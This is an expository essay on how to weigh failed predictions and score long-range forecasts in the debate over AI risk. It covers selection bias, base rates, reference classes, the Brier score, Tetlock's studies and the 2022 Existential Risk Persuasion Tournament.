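Suppose a writer wants to discredit some forecasters and searches 200 of their predictions for one that failed. If the forecasters are good and each prediction independently has a 5% chance of failing, the chance that all 200 came true is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500, so the writer is almost certain to find a failure. The same is true if the forecasters are bad and half of their predictions fail.

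A **likelihood ratio** is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. Here the evidence is that the writer found a failed prediction, and the ratio for bad forecasters over good ones is about 1.00004. A reader who thought bad and good forecasters equally likely before seeing the example should still think them about equally likely afterward.

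Now suppose the writer draws one prediction at random, and it failed. That had a 50% chance of happening with the bad forecasters and a 5% chance with the good ones, so the likelihood ratio is 10. A reader who started with even odds should now think the forecasters are ten times as likely to be bad as good, a probability of about 91%. The writer might quote the same failed prediction in both cases, and the only difference is how they found it.

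A longer list may still be weak evidence. Good forecasters with a 5% failure rate have a roughly 55% chance of producing at least ten failures in 200 predictions, so a list of ten gives a likelihood ratio of less than 2 in favor of a higher failure rate. Forty failures would be very strong evidence against a 5% rate, but only if the reader knew that the writer had searched 200 predictions, since forty out of 2,000 is a failure rate of just 2%. The 37 entries in the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions are hard to interpret without knowing how many forecasts there were to choose from.

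The problem shrinks when there are few predictions to search. If a forecaster has made only three dated predictions, the chance of finding at least one failure is about 14% at the low failure rate and 88% at the high one, a ratio of about 6. This is one reason it is fairer to cite a person's own short record than to search the whole history of technology. The same problem affects both sides of the AI dispute, since someone looking for an eminent scientist who wrongly called an invention impossible is also almost sure to find one.

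### False alarms and useful warnings

Even a complete list of false alarms would not show that warnings are worthless. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 new technologies attracted serious warnings and 900 did not.

| | Proved harmful | Proved harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 technologies with a warning | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| 900 technologies without a warning | 30 | 870 | 3.3% |

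Here, a technology with a warning is six times as likely to prove harmful as one without, so the warnings are informative even though four in five came to nothing. A critic could accurately cite the 80 false alarms, but they would not justify ignoring the warnings.

If 180 of the 900 technologies without a warning had proved harmful instead of 30, the share would be 20% in both rows, and a warning would not help predict harm. The critic's list would still contain the same 80 false alarms. To judge whether warnings are useful, we have to compare the share of harmful technologies in the two rows, and collections of false alarms leave out the second row, the technologies that nobody warned about. To fill in the table with real data, somebody would have to settle on a list of technologies before looking up the warnings. They would also have to decide how to classify warnings that people heeded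 in time, which would otherwise count as false alarms.

A warning that is probably false can still show people where to look more closely, as a medical test can. Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, imagine a disease that infects one person in 1,000 and a test that detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. If 1,000 people take the test, about 51 test positive and only one of them is ill. A health authority could still contain the disease by quarantining those 51 people, whereas without the test it would have to quarantine all 1,000. It could also give the 51 a better and more expensive test.

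### When a precaution is worth taking

The quarantine makes sense because confining 50 healthy people is a small burden compared with an epidemic. A simple formula covers cases like this. Let *C* be the burden of a precaution, *L* the loss it would fully prevent, and *p* the probability of that loss. Without the precaution, people lose *pL* on average. The precaution is worth taking when *pL* is greater than *C*, or when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

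Suppose each harmful technology in the invented table does $100 million of damage and a precaution costs $10 million per technology. A precaution is then worth taking if the chance of harm is above 10%. Taking precautions with all 100 technologies that attracted warnings costs $1 billion and averts $2 billion of damage, although 80 of the precautions turn out to be unnecessary. Precautions with the other 900 would cost $9 billion and avert $3 billion of damage, so they are not worth taking.

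The threshold rises if a precaution works badly. In this example, a precaution that averts only half the loss is worth taking only if the probability of the loss is at least 20%. The calculation must also include any harm the precaution does, which was very great in India's sterilization campaign.

Häggström points out that Hattiangadi's conclusion could mean either that the chance of superhuman AI by 2030 is insignificant, or that people should ignore the possibility however likely it is. The second reading can't be right when a danger has a large *L* and the precaution is manageable. Isidor Rabi made this point when he told Enrico Fermi that 10% is not a remote possibility if it means dying.

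Häggström adds a reason to think that the loss, *L*, is unusually large for AI. Trial and error has mostly served people well, because when an inventor died in a crash, others learned from it and improved the design. If somebody launches a superintelligence whose goals conflict with human values, there may be nobody left to learn from the mistake. This is a good argument for thinking ahead, but it concerns the size of the loss and doesn't show how probable the loss is.

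Many people distrust this kind of reasoning because a large enough loss seems to justify anything. If the loss is the death of all 8 billion people, a precaution that kills one person is worth taking whenever the chance of that loss is above one in 8 billion. Nobody can tell a chance of one in 8 billion from one in 8 trillion, so the decision would rest on a guess. Philosophers discuss an extreme case called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands money and threatens to kill an unimaginable number of people by magic. However unlikely the threat is, the stranger can name a number of victims big enough to make paying seem worthwhile.

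Almost everyone agrees that one shouldn't pay the mugger, but they disagree about why. Some would ignore all probabilities below a cutoff, though any cutoff looks arbitrary. Others argue that for each far-fetched disaster a precaution might prevent, there is an equally far-fetched one it might cause.

The objection is strong against anyone who says that a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction is enough to justify stopping AI research. It is much weaker against Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance above 10%. Hubinger's critics have to argue that his estimate is too high, and his supporters have to defend it. Neither side can do this with a selected example, because it doesn't show how often such predictions fail.

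### Reference class tennis

One way to estimate a probability is to ask how often similar things have happened. Forecasters call this the *outside view*, and they call reasoning from the details of the case the *inside view*. The outside view can be very accurate. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked when they had finished earlier essays, they said one day before the deadline. They would have made a better forecast by using that answer instead of their plans.

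In October 2005 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a mailing list about whether anybody could do this for AI. Yudkowsky said that no past situation was similar enough. Hanson suggested collecting predictions of events that the forecaster had called unlike anything before, and checking how many of the events happened and when. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson had chosen that reference class with a good idea of what he would find, and asked why he didn't use predictions by people whose names end in N. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), Hanson accepted that leaving out cases for this reason could bias the result. But he thought people did so poorly when they reasoned from the details of a case that "even a crude outside view" would usually serve them much better.

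The argument was still going on five years later, when Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, named the problem "reference class tennis" and compared three reference classes people might use for self-improving AI.

| Who proposed it | Reference class | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| taw, a contributor to the same blog | Beliefs that a new world is coming, good or evil | Nothing much will happen |
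| Hanson | Animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which grew faster than the last | The economy will start to double every week or two |
| Yudkowsky | The origin of life, and the start of human design after a long period of evolution | Anyone who expects things to go on as before will be badly wrong |

Yudkowsky didn't recommend his own class either. He wrote that whatever happens, people will be able to say afterwards that it resembled one class and not the others. He thought the outside view works when the new case is as similar to past cases as they are to each other. A student's essays are that similar, but he didn't think farming and self-improving AI are. He preferred to reason about causes and accept that this would give only weak, vague predictions.

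Hanson answered in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion. He thought outside and inside views differ in degree. An outside view uses surface features that many people have found informative, while an inside view uses hidden features and longer chains of inference. He wanted Yudkowsky to look at how reliable other people's forecasts had been when they used ideas such as "intelligence" and "self-improving".

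Yudkowsky's test is good, and most of the comparisons in the AI dispute fail it. Coffee, famine and nuclear war are no more like each other than they are like AI. But Hanson was right to be suspicious of long chains of inference. Yudkowsky had used one when he wrongly expected his group's "seed AI" to take off around 2008 or 2010.

By 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo thought the phrase "outside view" was doing more harm than good. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, he lists things he had heard people call by that name, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, adjusting a guess for bias, and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. By his rough estimate, only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. He complained that the shared name gave the other methods the good reputation of reference-class forecasting, which people had tested.

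Kokotajlo didn't object to any of the methods, and said he loved reference classes, but he asked people to name the method they were using. He suggested "analogy" for a comparison that rests on a few cases or a loose resemblance. Most arguments from failed predictions are analogies in this sense, including Kokotajlo's later comparison of Yudkowsky to Szilard. The label is useful because nobody expects to get a percentage from an analogy.

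### The same argument about scientific theories

Philosophers of science have argued for more than a century about what past failures show, and have examined the logic more closely than most people in the AI dispute. Scientific realists believe that successful theories are probably true, or nearly so, while their opponents point to successful theories that scientists later abandoned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* traces the dispute back to Paris in the 1890s, where both sides were already choosing their examples. Leo Tolstoy argued that some of the science of his day would surely look foolish to later generations, because each year's discoveries were later "admitted to be ridiculous mistakes". The physiologist Charles Richet replied with a failed prediction from 1823, when two scientists were almost certain that nobody would ever isolate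 the colouring matter of blood. Forty years later, others had done it.

The best-known modern version comes from the philosopher Larry Laudan. In 1981 he listed about a dozen once-successful theories that scientists now reject, among them the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric. He said the list could go on "ad nauseam". He thought that for every successful theory that still seems to describe real things, one could find half a dozen once-successful theories that do not. On the most common reading, he concluded that today's successful theories are probably false as well.

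Peter Lewis replied in 2001 that this argument neglects the base rate. Suppose that scientists have proposed 1,000 theories, of which only 20 are true. All the true ones succeed, and so do 5% of the false ones. That makes 69 successful theories, of which 49 are false. A historian could list many successful theories that turned out to be false, but success would still be evidence that a theory is true, because it raises the chance from 2% to 29%. Most of the successful theories are false because so many more false theories were proposed. Likewise, false alarms about new technologies can outnumber true ones because most new technologies do little harm.

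Moti Mizrahi objected to how Laudan chose his cases. He collected 124 theories from various sources and picked 40 at random. Scientists still accepted 72% of them, had abandoned only 15%, and disputed the rest. This doesn't prove that most theories are true, because scientists may later abandon some they now accept. But it is very far from Laudan's ratio of six to one, and it suggests how much a hand-picked list can mislead.

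Magnus and Callender argue that random sampling would not settle the matter either. They compare the history of science to an urn of balls, half of which are poured into a second urn. Someone who draws only from the second urn can learn about the first only if both contain the same mixture. Laudan's cases all come from the past, and the two sides dispute whether present theories are like past ones. A random sample of old warnings would have a similar problem, because people who worry about AI think it differs from earlier technologies in ways that matter.

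Some philosophers think Lewis's criticism misses the point. Saatsi (2005), in *Pessimistic induction and two fallacies*, defends Laudan's argument by returning to its original purpose, and says that realists should attack its premises instead. Stathis Psillos reads Laudan as trying to break the link between success and truth, which is the realists' reason for believing current theories. On that reading, Laudan was arguing much as Häggström did against Hattiangadi, and didn't need to know the overall failure rate. His argument still depended on cases in which the false part of a theory was responsible for its success, so Psillos and other realists have examined the old theories to see which parts explain their success.

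Magnus and Callender would rather examine particular claims than argue about science as a whole. Max Planck, once a forceful opponent of atoms, came to accept them because of arguments and experiments about atoms, not because someone counted how many theories about atoms had turned out to be true.

### Whether examples persuade people

Selected examples do harm mainly when they persuade people. Allen and Preiss (1997) combined 15 experiments in which some people read an anecdote about a single case and others read statistics, and found that statistics were slightly more persuasive. The correlation was 0.101, so the type of evidence accounted for only about 1% of the variation in how far people were persuaded.

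Later analyses found that whether stories or statistics are more persuasive depends on the circumstances. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015) found that in health campaigns, statistics influence beliefs and attitudes more, while stories influence intentions more. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020), which examined 61 papers, found that anecdotes were more persuasive when people were emotionally involved, for example because the threat was severe or affected them personally, and that statistics were more persuasive when they weren't. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) found that stories made people see environmental risks as greater and made them more willing to act.

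Human extinction is a severe threat that would affect everybody, so Freling and colleagues' result suggests that anecdotes should be persuasive in arguments about AI. This inference is tentative, however. In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices persuaders might face, including whether to tell a story. The average differences were small, and the format that did better on average could easily do worse in the next study.

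Anecdotes have a clearer advantage in memory. *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2024) reports experiments in which the effect of a statistic on people's beliefs faded by 73% within a day, while the effect of a story faded by only 32%. A reader who learns both the overall failure rate of forecasts and the story of Rutherford's "moonshine" will probably remember the story better.

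Stories can also keep some of their influence after people learn that they are irrelevant. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), in *Learning From False Stories*, asked 1,500 people to judge imaginary companies. For each company, participants saw an analyst's verdict, either alone or with a short story to support it. They then learned that for half of the companies this information was about a different company. In those cases, a verdict alone still shifted their estimates by about one percentage point, and a verdict with a story shifted them by 4.2 points. Participants were also more confident in their beliefs after the irrelevant stories, even though those beliefs were further from the correct answer. The extra effect disappeared with neutral stories.

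These effects are small, and judging an imaginary company is not much like judging AI risk. But Lord Kelvin's sentence about flying machines and Marvin Minsky's "three to eight years" are vivid and far from neutral, so they may keep influencing people who know that neither quotation is reliable.

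## Scoring long-range technology forecasts

In *How feasible is long-range forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) calls most arguments about whether anyone can forecast ten or more years ahead "purely anecdotal". Writers list a few old forecasts that now look prescient, or a few that failed badly, depending on which side they take. Muehlhauser wanted to know how often long-range forecasts come true, which requires scoring a whole set of them. He found a few studies that had done this, but learned less from them than he had hoped.

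### What a fair score requires

Scorers should choose the forecasts by a rule fixed in advance, such as taking every dated forecast in a particular report. Otherwise they can drop cases after seeing the outcomes.

The forecasts also have to be precise. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, which anyone can compare with the actual 6.1 billion. A 1964 forecast was that automation would advance by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count, and the wording doesn't make that clear.

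Forecasters should state their confidence as a number. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote those words later said he had meant odds of three to one against. Kennedy took the phrase as more encouraging, and the invasion was a disaster.

A forecaster can get nearly everything right by sticking to easy questions, so a score means little unless it is compared with that of a simple method, such as assuming that nothing will change or giving the base rate every time. The scoring rule should also reward forecasters for stating the probability they really believe, as the Brier score does.

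### The Brier score

For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% probability scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average across all questions, and lower is better.

Suppose three people each answer the same ten questions, and only one of the ten events happens.

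| Probability given to every event | Total for the nine that did not happen | Score for the one that did | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The person who said 10% every time has the best average score. But a critic who quoted only the event that happened could make that person look foolish for giving it one chance in ten. On that event alone, the person who said 50% looks wisest, despite having by far the worst average. Enrico Fermi's 10% estimate for a chain reaction may have been a sensible forecast of this kind, but nobody has nine similar forecasts of his to score alongside it.

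Squaring the gap between *f* and *x* rewards honesty. If people believe an event has probability *p* but say *q*, their expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). They can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when they say what they believe. Without squaring, the rule would reward exaggeration. In the example, always saying 10% would then score 0.18 and always saying zero would score 0.10, so someone who believed 10% would do better to say zero.

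The 10% forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, since one event in ten happened, but did not indicate which one it would be. Someone who gave 60% to that event and 5% to each of the others would have scored about 0.02. Distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't is a separate skill, which forecasters call discrimination or resolution.

### Tetlock's experts

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts that he could score this way. For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, 284 experts gave some 82,000 probabilities. A typical question asked whether a country's economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same over the next five years. The three answers covered every possibility, so a random guesser, whom Tetlock pictured as a chimp throwing darts, would be right a third of the time. He asked the experts about countries they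 specialised in and countries they didn't.

In a *Foreign Policy* article excerpted in The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting* (2012), Tetlock and Michael Horowitz wrote that most experts predicting five years ahead did "only marginally better than dart-throwing chimps". The scores Muehlhauser took from the book show a smaller decline than people often infer from this remark, which they take to mean that accuracy falls to the level of chance within five years. The experts' probabilities typically missed the true frequencies by about 15 percentage points on forecasts of one or two years, and by about 16 points on longer forecasts, usually of three to five years. The share of the variation in outcomes that they predicted fell from about 16% to 13%. Experts answering outside their speciality did about as well on the longer forecasts, and their calibration was slightly better.

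Tetlock has since written that the book did not show that experts were no better than chimps, and that it had no data on whether forecasting more than five years ahead is futile. It did show that specialists struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields, and often struggled to beat a simple extrapolation of base rates. That is a good reason not to accept a forecast about AI just because an expert made it, though not to dismiss all such forecasts as worthless.

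Tetlock then helped run the Good Judgment Project, which competed from 2011 to 2015 in a forecasting tournament funded by an American intelligence research agency. The project called its most accurate participants superforecasters. About a year before a question closed, ordinary participants' forecasts were on the right side of 50% about as often as random guesses would be, while superforecasters did substantially better. Superforecasters were about as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead. This suggests their accuracy might decline slowly over longer periods, but most of the project's questions were about events only one to six months ahead.

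### A check after twenty-five years

A few of Tetlock's early questions had deadlines 25 years away, and the last of these passed in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored the answers of 13 people questioned in 1988 and 34 questioned in 1997. Some questions asked which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and others asked where borders would change or regions break away. These are the Brier scores for the 25-year forecasts:

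| Subject | Always "no change" | Always the base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders and secession | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation forecast it better than everyone else. On average, they gave a probability of 72% to the cases in which a country declared itself a nuclear power (India, Pakistan and North Korea) and 9% to the others. The base-rate method had an unfair advantage because it used frequencies that nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997. Specialists in borders did no better than other forecasters in their field, though both groups beat the simple methods.

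Some long-range forecasts can therefore be quite good, but Tetlock and colleagues claim little more than that. They had few forecasters, who spent about a minute on each country. They also chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters "a fighting chance", and they call their questions a "deliberately biased sample". A new technology that might transform the world in a few years is very different from these subjects.

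The 1997 group also estimated the chance of nuclear war over the next ten years. Proliferation specialists put it at 5% and others at 13%. No war occurred, so the specialists scored better. If one had, they would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 for the others. Scores for forecasts of rare disasters depend heavily on the one outcome that happened to occur.

Tetlock and colleagues suggest a logarithmic score for such questions. When an event happens, this score is −ln(*f*), where *f* is the probability the forecaster gave it. If a catastrophe occurs, someone who gave it 1% and someone who gave it 0.01% get almost the same Brier score, 0.98 and 1.00. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2, so the second person gets twice the penalty.

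### What counts as a correct technology forecast

Researchers who score old technology forecasts have reported success rates from 14% to 89%. Much of the difference comes from what they count as a success.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) applied a strict timing rule to about 300 forecasts. The event had to happen within 30% of the predicted wait, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was right only if the event came between 1997 and 2003. About 38% of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those looking further did. The forecasters overestimated the wait as often as they underestimated it, which does not fit the common belief that technology forecasters are nearly always too optimistic.

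Fye and colleagues also found that quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were best at predicting when an event would happen. Forecasts based on expert opinion were more likely to describe events that eventually happened. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's chess forecast, which came true decades late, fits this pattern.

Kott and Perconti (2018) used more generous scoring in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 statements about the year 2020 from five sources published around the 1990s, one of them a war novel. Ten senior scientists working for the US Army scored the statements, giving partial credit where it seemed fair. A forecast counted as correct if any advanced country had the technology by 2020, even as a tested prototype, however early it had arrived. The average score was 0.76.

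The 14% and the 76% do not contradict each other, because a technology that arrived ten years early would have counted as a failure under Fye and colleagues' rule. Kott and Perconti also report that 81% of the statements were at least half right and that 89% pointed to promising areas of research, so a writer could quote whichever figure suited the argument.

Some of their choices make even the 76% hard to interpret. They published in 2018, so the scientists were scoring forecasts two years before the deadline. They also removed the forecasters' caveats, so a statement that a technology might be available by 2020 if research went well became a statement that it would be. This was unfair to forecasters who had been careful. The list also includes near-opposites, so some forecasts were almost bound to be right. Two sources expected aircraft to carry lasers that could destroy other aircraft,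 while a third expected no laser weapons on air or ground vehicles at all.

An older set of forecasts, from Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 book *The Year 2000*, did worse. The book listed a hundred innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright 2002), a panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of the hundred "good and timely". The list is a good test of calibration because Kahn and Wiener indicated how confident they were. According to *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016), they expected 90 to 95% of the items to come true, and about 45% did. If they had assigned a probability of 92% to each item, their Brier score would have been about 0.47, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by assigning 50% to each.

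All three studies found that forecasts about computing did better than most others. Albright's panel judged about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications to be correct. Kott and Perconti's average score was 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. Albright suggests that computers were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to extend.

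This offers some encouragement to people who forecast AI by extrapolating the growth of computing power, but computing power is only part of what they are predicting. Simon and I. J. Good could see that computers were improving quickly, but they misjudged how long machines would take to match human thinking.

### When the markers misread the forecast

Muehlhauser also commissioned a study for the foundation Open Philanthropy that covered only forecasts of ten years or more. That study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents, including *The Year 2000* and *The Limits to Growth*. Mullins's team could verify 435 of them and analysed 423. The team concluded that the forecasts were more accurate than uninformed guesses, that extending trends worked better than expert opinion, and that forecasts of more than twenty years were no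 less accurate than ten-year forecasts.

These results are encouraging for forecasters, but Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from them. The study treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, which led to some strange marks. One forecast, from a 1975 document, was that NASA's deep-space stations would have certain antennas in 1985. The markers counted it as wrong by 13 years because the stations already had them in 1972. Another was that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would be registered as employed in 1990. The true figure was fairly close, at 58.5%, but the forecast failed because employment had passed 55% in 1985, just too early for the 30% rule.

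Some forecasts did not fit the method, which was built around arrival dates. One correctly said that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, but it gave no arrival date to check. Impossibility claims and reassurances about new technology often take this form, so such a method cannot score them properly.

### Dated predictions of human-level AI

It is too early to give most predictions of human-level AI a final score. The ones whose dates have passed were wrong about the date, and the rest have not come due. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) instead compared 95 dated predictions with one another and found that the most common kind put AI 15 to 25 years away. They concluded that experts contradicted each other considerably, and that expert predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like past predictions that had failed.

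The comparison between experts and non-experts in Armstrong and Sotala (2012) was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their public dataset did not divide people into experts and non-experts, and traced the mistake to an error in building and reading a spreadsheet. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her, so their paper no longer supports the claim that AI researchers know no more than the public about when AI will arrive.

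The correction does not show that experts know more, and the disagreement among the predictions remains a problem. If two people give very different dates for the same event, at least one is badly wrong. The cluster at 15 to 25 years is weaker evidence, though critics can use it to support the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. The most common answer need not be a majority answer, and the dataset leaves out anyone who declined to name a date. Donald Michie's 1972 poll also suggests that many early researchers expected a much longer wait.

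### Seven reasons old forecasts teach so little

Muehlhauser gives seven reasons why he could learn so little from past long-range forecasts:

1. Many are too vague to mark.
2. Some precise ones are still hard to check. For a 1967 forecast of how many Americans would be 14 or older in 2000, the markers found two sources that disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only people of 15 and over.
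3. Forecasters rarely put a number on their confidence.
4. There is usually no simple method to compare them with, so nobody knows how hard the questions were.
5. Forecasters had little incentive to be accurate. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known studies ever went back to check them.
6. Very few studies were designed to show *why* some forecasts did better than others.
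7. Past forecasts may differ too much from the ones people want to make now.

People making new forecasts can deal with most of these problems, and the organisers of recent AI forecasting tournaments have tried to. The seventh is harder because it is the reference class problem again. Even if forecasts about satellites and farming scored perfectly, people would still argue about whether AI is similar enough to those subjects.

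By March 2022, Open Philanthropy's staff had made 2,850 predictions about grants and related events and scored 743 of them. The long-range predictions were not clearly less accurate than the short-range ones. But the staff chose what to predict, so they may have made long-range predictions only when the answer seemed fairly safe. They also usually scored their own predictions.

### What scoring cannot fix

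Researchers score a selected sample of documents. Open Philanthropy picked the sources for Mullins's study partly for their analytical rigour, and Kott and Perconti left out publications without enough technical detail. The results are therefore weak evidence about the casual remarks that fill most lists of failed predictions.

More forecasts drop out when researchers try to verify them. Mullins's team judged 761 of their forecasts clear enough to assess but could verify only 57% of them. If half of the verified forecasts had been right, the success rate for all 761 could have been anywhere from 29% to 71%, depending on how many of the unverified ones were right. The forecasts that drop out are unlikely to be a random selection, because vague forecasts and those on obscure subjects are harder to verify.

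Judges also disagree about what has happened. Eight of Kott and Perconti's scientists scored a forecast that a tank, gun or mortar would operate without a crew. Six gave it full marks, one gave it 0.7 and one gave it zero. All were senior scientists at the same organisation, using public information about physical machines. Judges deciding whether an AI has reached human level will probably find it harder to agree.

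The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) argues that a technology forecast can be successful without being accurate. This argument is convenient for forecasters, but it is right about warnings that people heeded. The warning about CFCs, for example, would score badly today because people acted to prevent the damage it predicted.

Forecasters can also score well while missing important technologies. An army that prepared for all 81 forecasts could still lose to a weapon that none of them mentioned. Kott and Perconti did not count the technologies that arrived without being forecast, and they call this perhaps a "far more profound limitation" than the others.

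## Scoring forecasts of AI progress and AI risk

Most of the old forecasts Muehlhauser examined were vague and lacked both probabilities and a simple baseline for comparison. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock works with, collected forecasts without these faults. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people answered questions about threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Some questions ran to 2100 and others could be scored within three years, so researchers could later check whether the people who did well on the short-term questions held different views about the long-term ones.

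### The 2022 tournament

About half the participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in one of the threats. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure and uses the results to weigh the benefits of research against its dangers. Participants first forecast alone. Superforecasters and specialists then discussed the questions in separate groups, before the organisers merged the groups and everyone forecast again. The Forecasting Research Institute rewarded people for accuracy and for explanations that made other participants' forecasts more accurate.

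The two groups disagreed most about AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Four months of discussion barely changed this. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say the stalemate would be less puzzling if people had been looking for support for what they already believed than if they had been carefully weighing evidence. They note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, where events could soon prove them wrong.

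That pattern fits an innocent explanation equally well. Someone who thinks the danger will come from AI far more capable than today's would also expect little to go wrong in the next few years.

### What had happened by mid-2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Four of these concerned AI's performance on tests. Three were about the benchmarks MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). The fourth was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened.

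| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters did worse. On average, the experts gave these outcomes about 2.5 times as much probability as the superforecasters did, which is a likelihood ratio of 2.5 in favour of the experts' view of AI. Multiplying the probabilities for all four results would raise the ratio to about 65, but that would be right only if the results were independent. All four had a common cause, the rapid improvement of language models, so anyone who underestimated that improvement was likely to get all four wrong. Together, the results are therefore stronger evidence than one result alone, but much weaker than four independent results.

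The olympiad result is the most striking of the 38 and unlike the others. It is already tempting for people worried about AI to quote, because some of the world's best forecasters gave only a 2.3% chance to something that happened within three years. But both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million, 60 times the actual amount.

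The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both fields. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about the climate technologies. Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate.

Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individuals did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or about unlikely events that did not occur. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts and may have been slightly better than assuming no change, but it did not beat extending the trend.

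### Short-run accuracy and views about risk

The organisers hoped that accuracy on the short-term questions would show whose long-range judgement to trust, but so far it has not. They divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The results therefore give neither critics nor people worried about AI grounds to say that the better forecasters in this tournament agreed with them.

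The result leaves open whether accuracy is relevant to judging risk, because 38 questions, few of them about AI, may be too few to reveal a connection. The near-term questions may also have favored forecasters who habitually predict no change. Sempere points out in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that this habit works well until there is a sudden change. He imagines a world with a 2% chance of a great catastrophe each year. That world has an 82% chance of getting through ten years unharmed (0.98¹⁰), and if it does, a forecaster who said "almost zero" every year will have a better record than one who correctly said 2%.

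More of the tournament's questions can be scored in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The organisers evidently could not find a test of human-level AI that everyone would accept, so they used one well-known person's opinion.

### Earlier contests

Two earlier efforts also found that AI did better on tests than forecasters expected. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes an experiment that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. In the first year, both AI experts and superforecasters thought it very unlikely that AI would score as high as it did on tests such as MATH. By the second year the AI experts had adjusted, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

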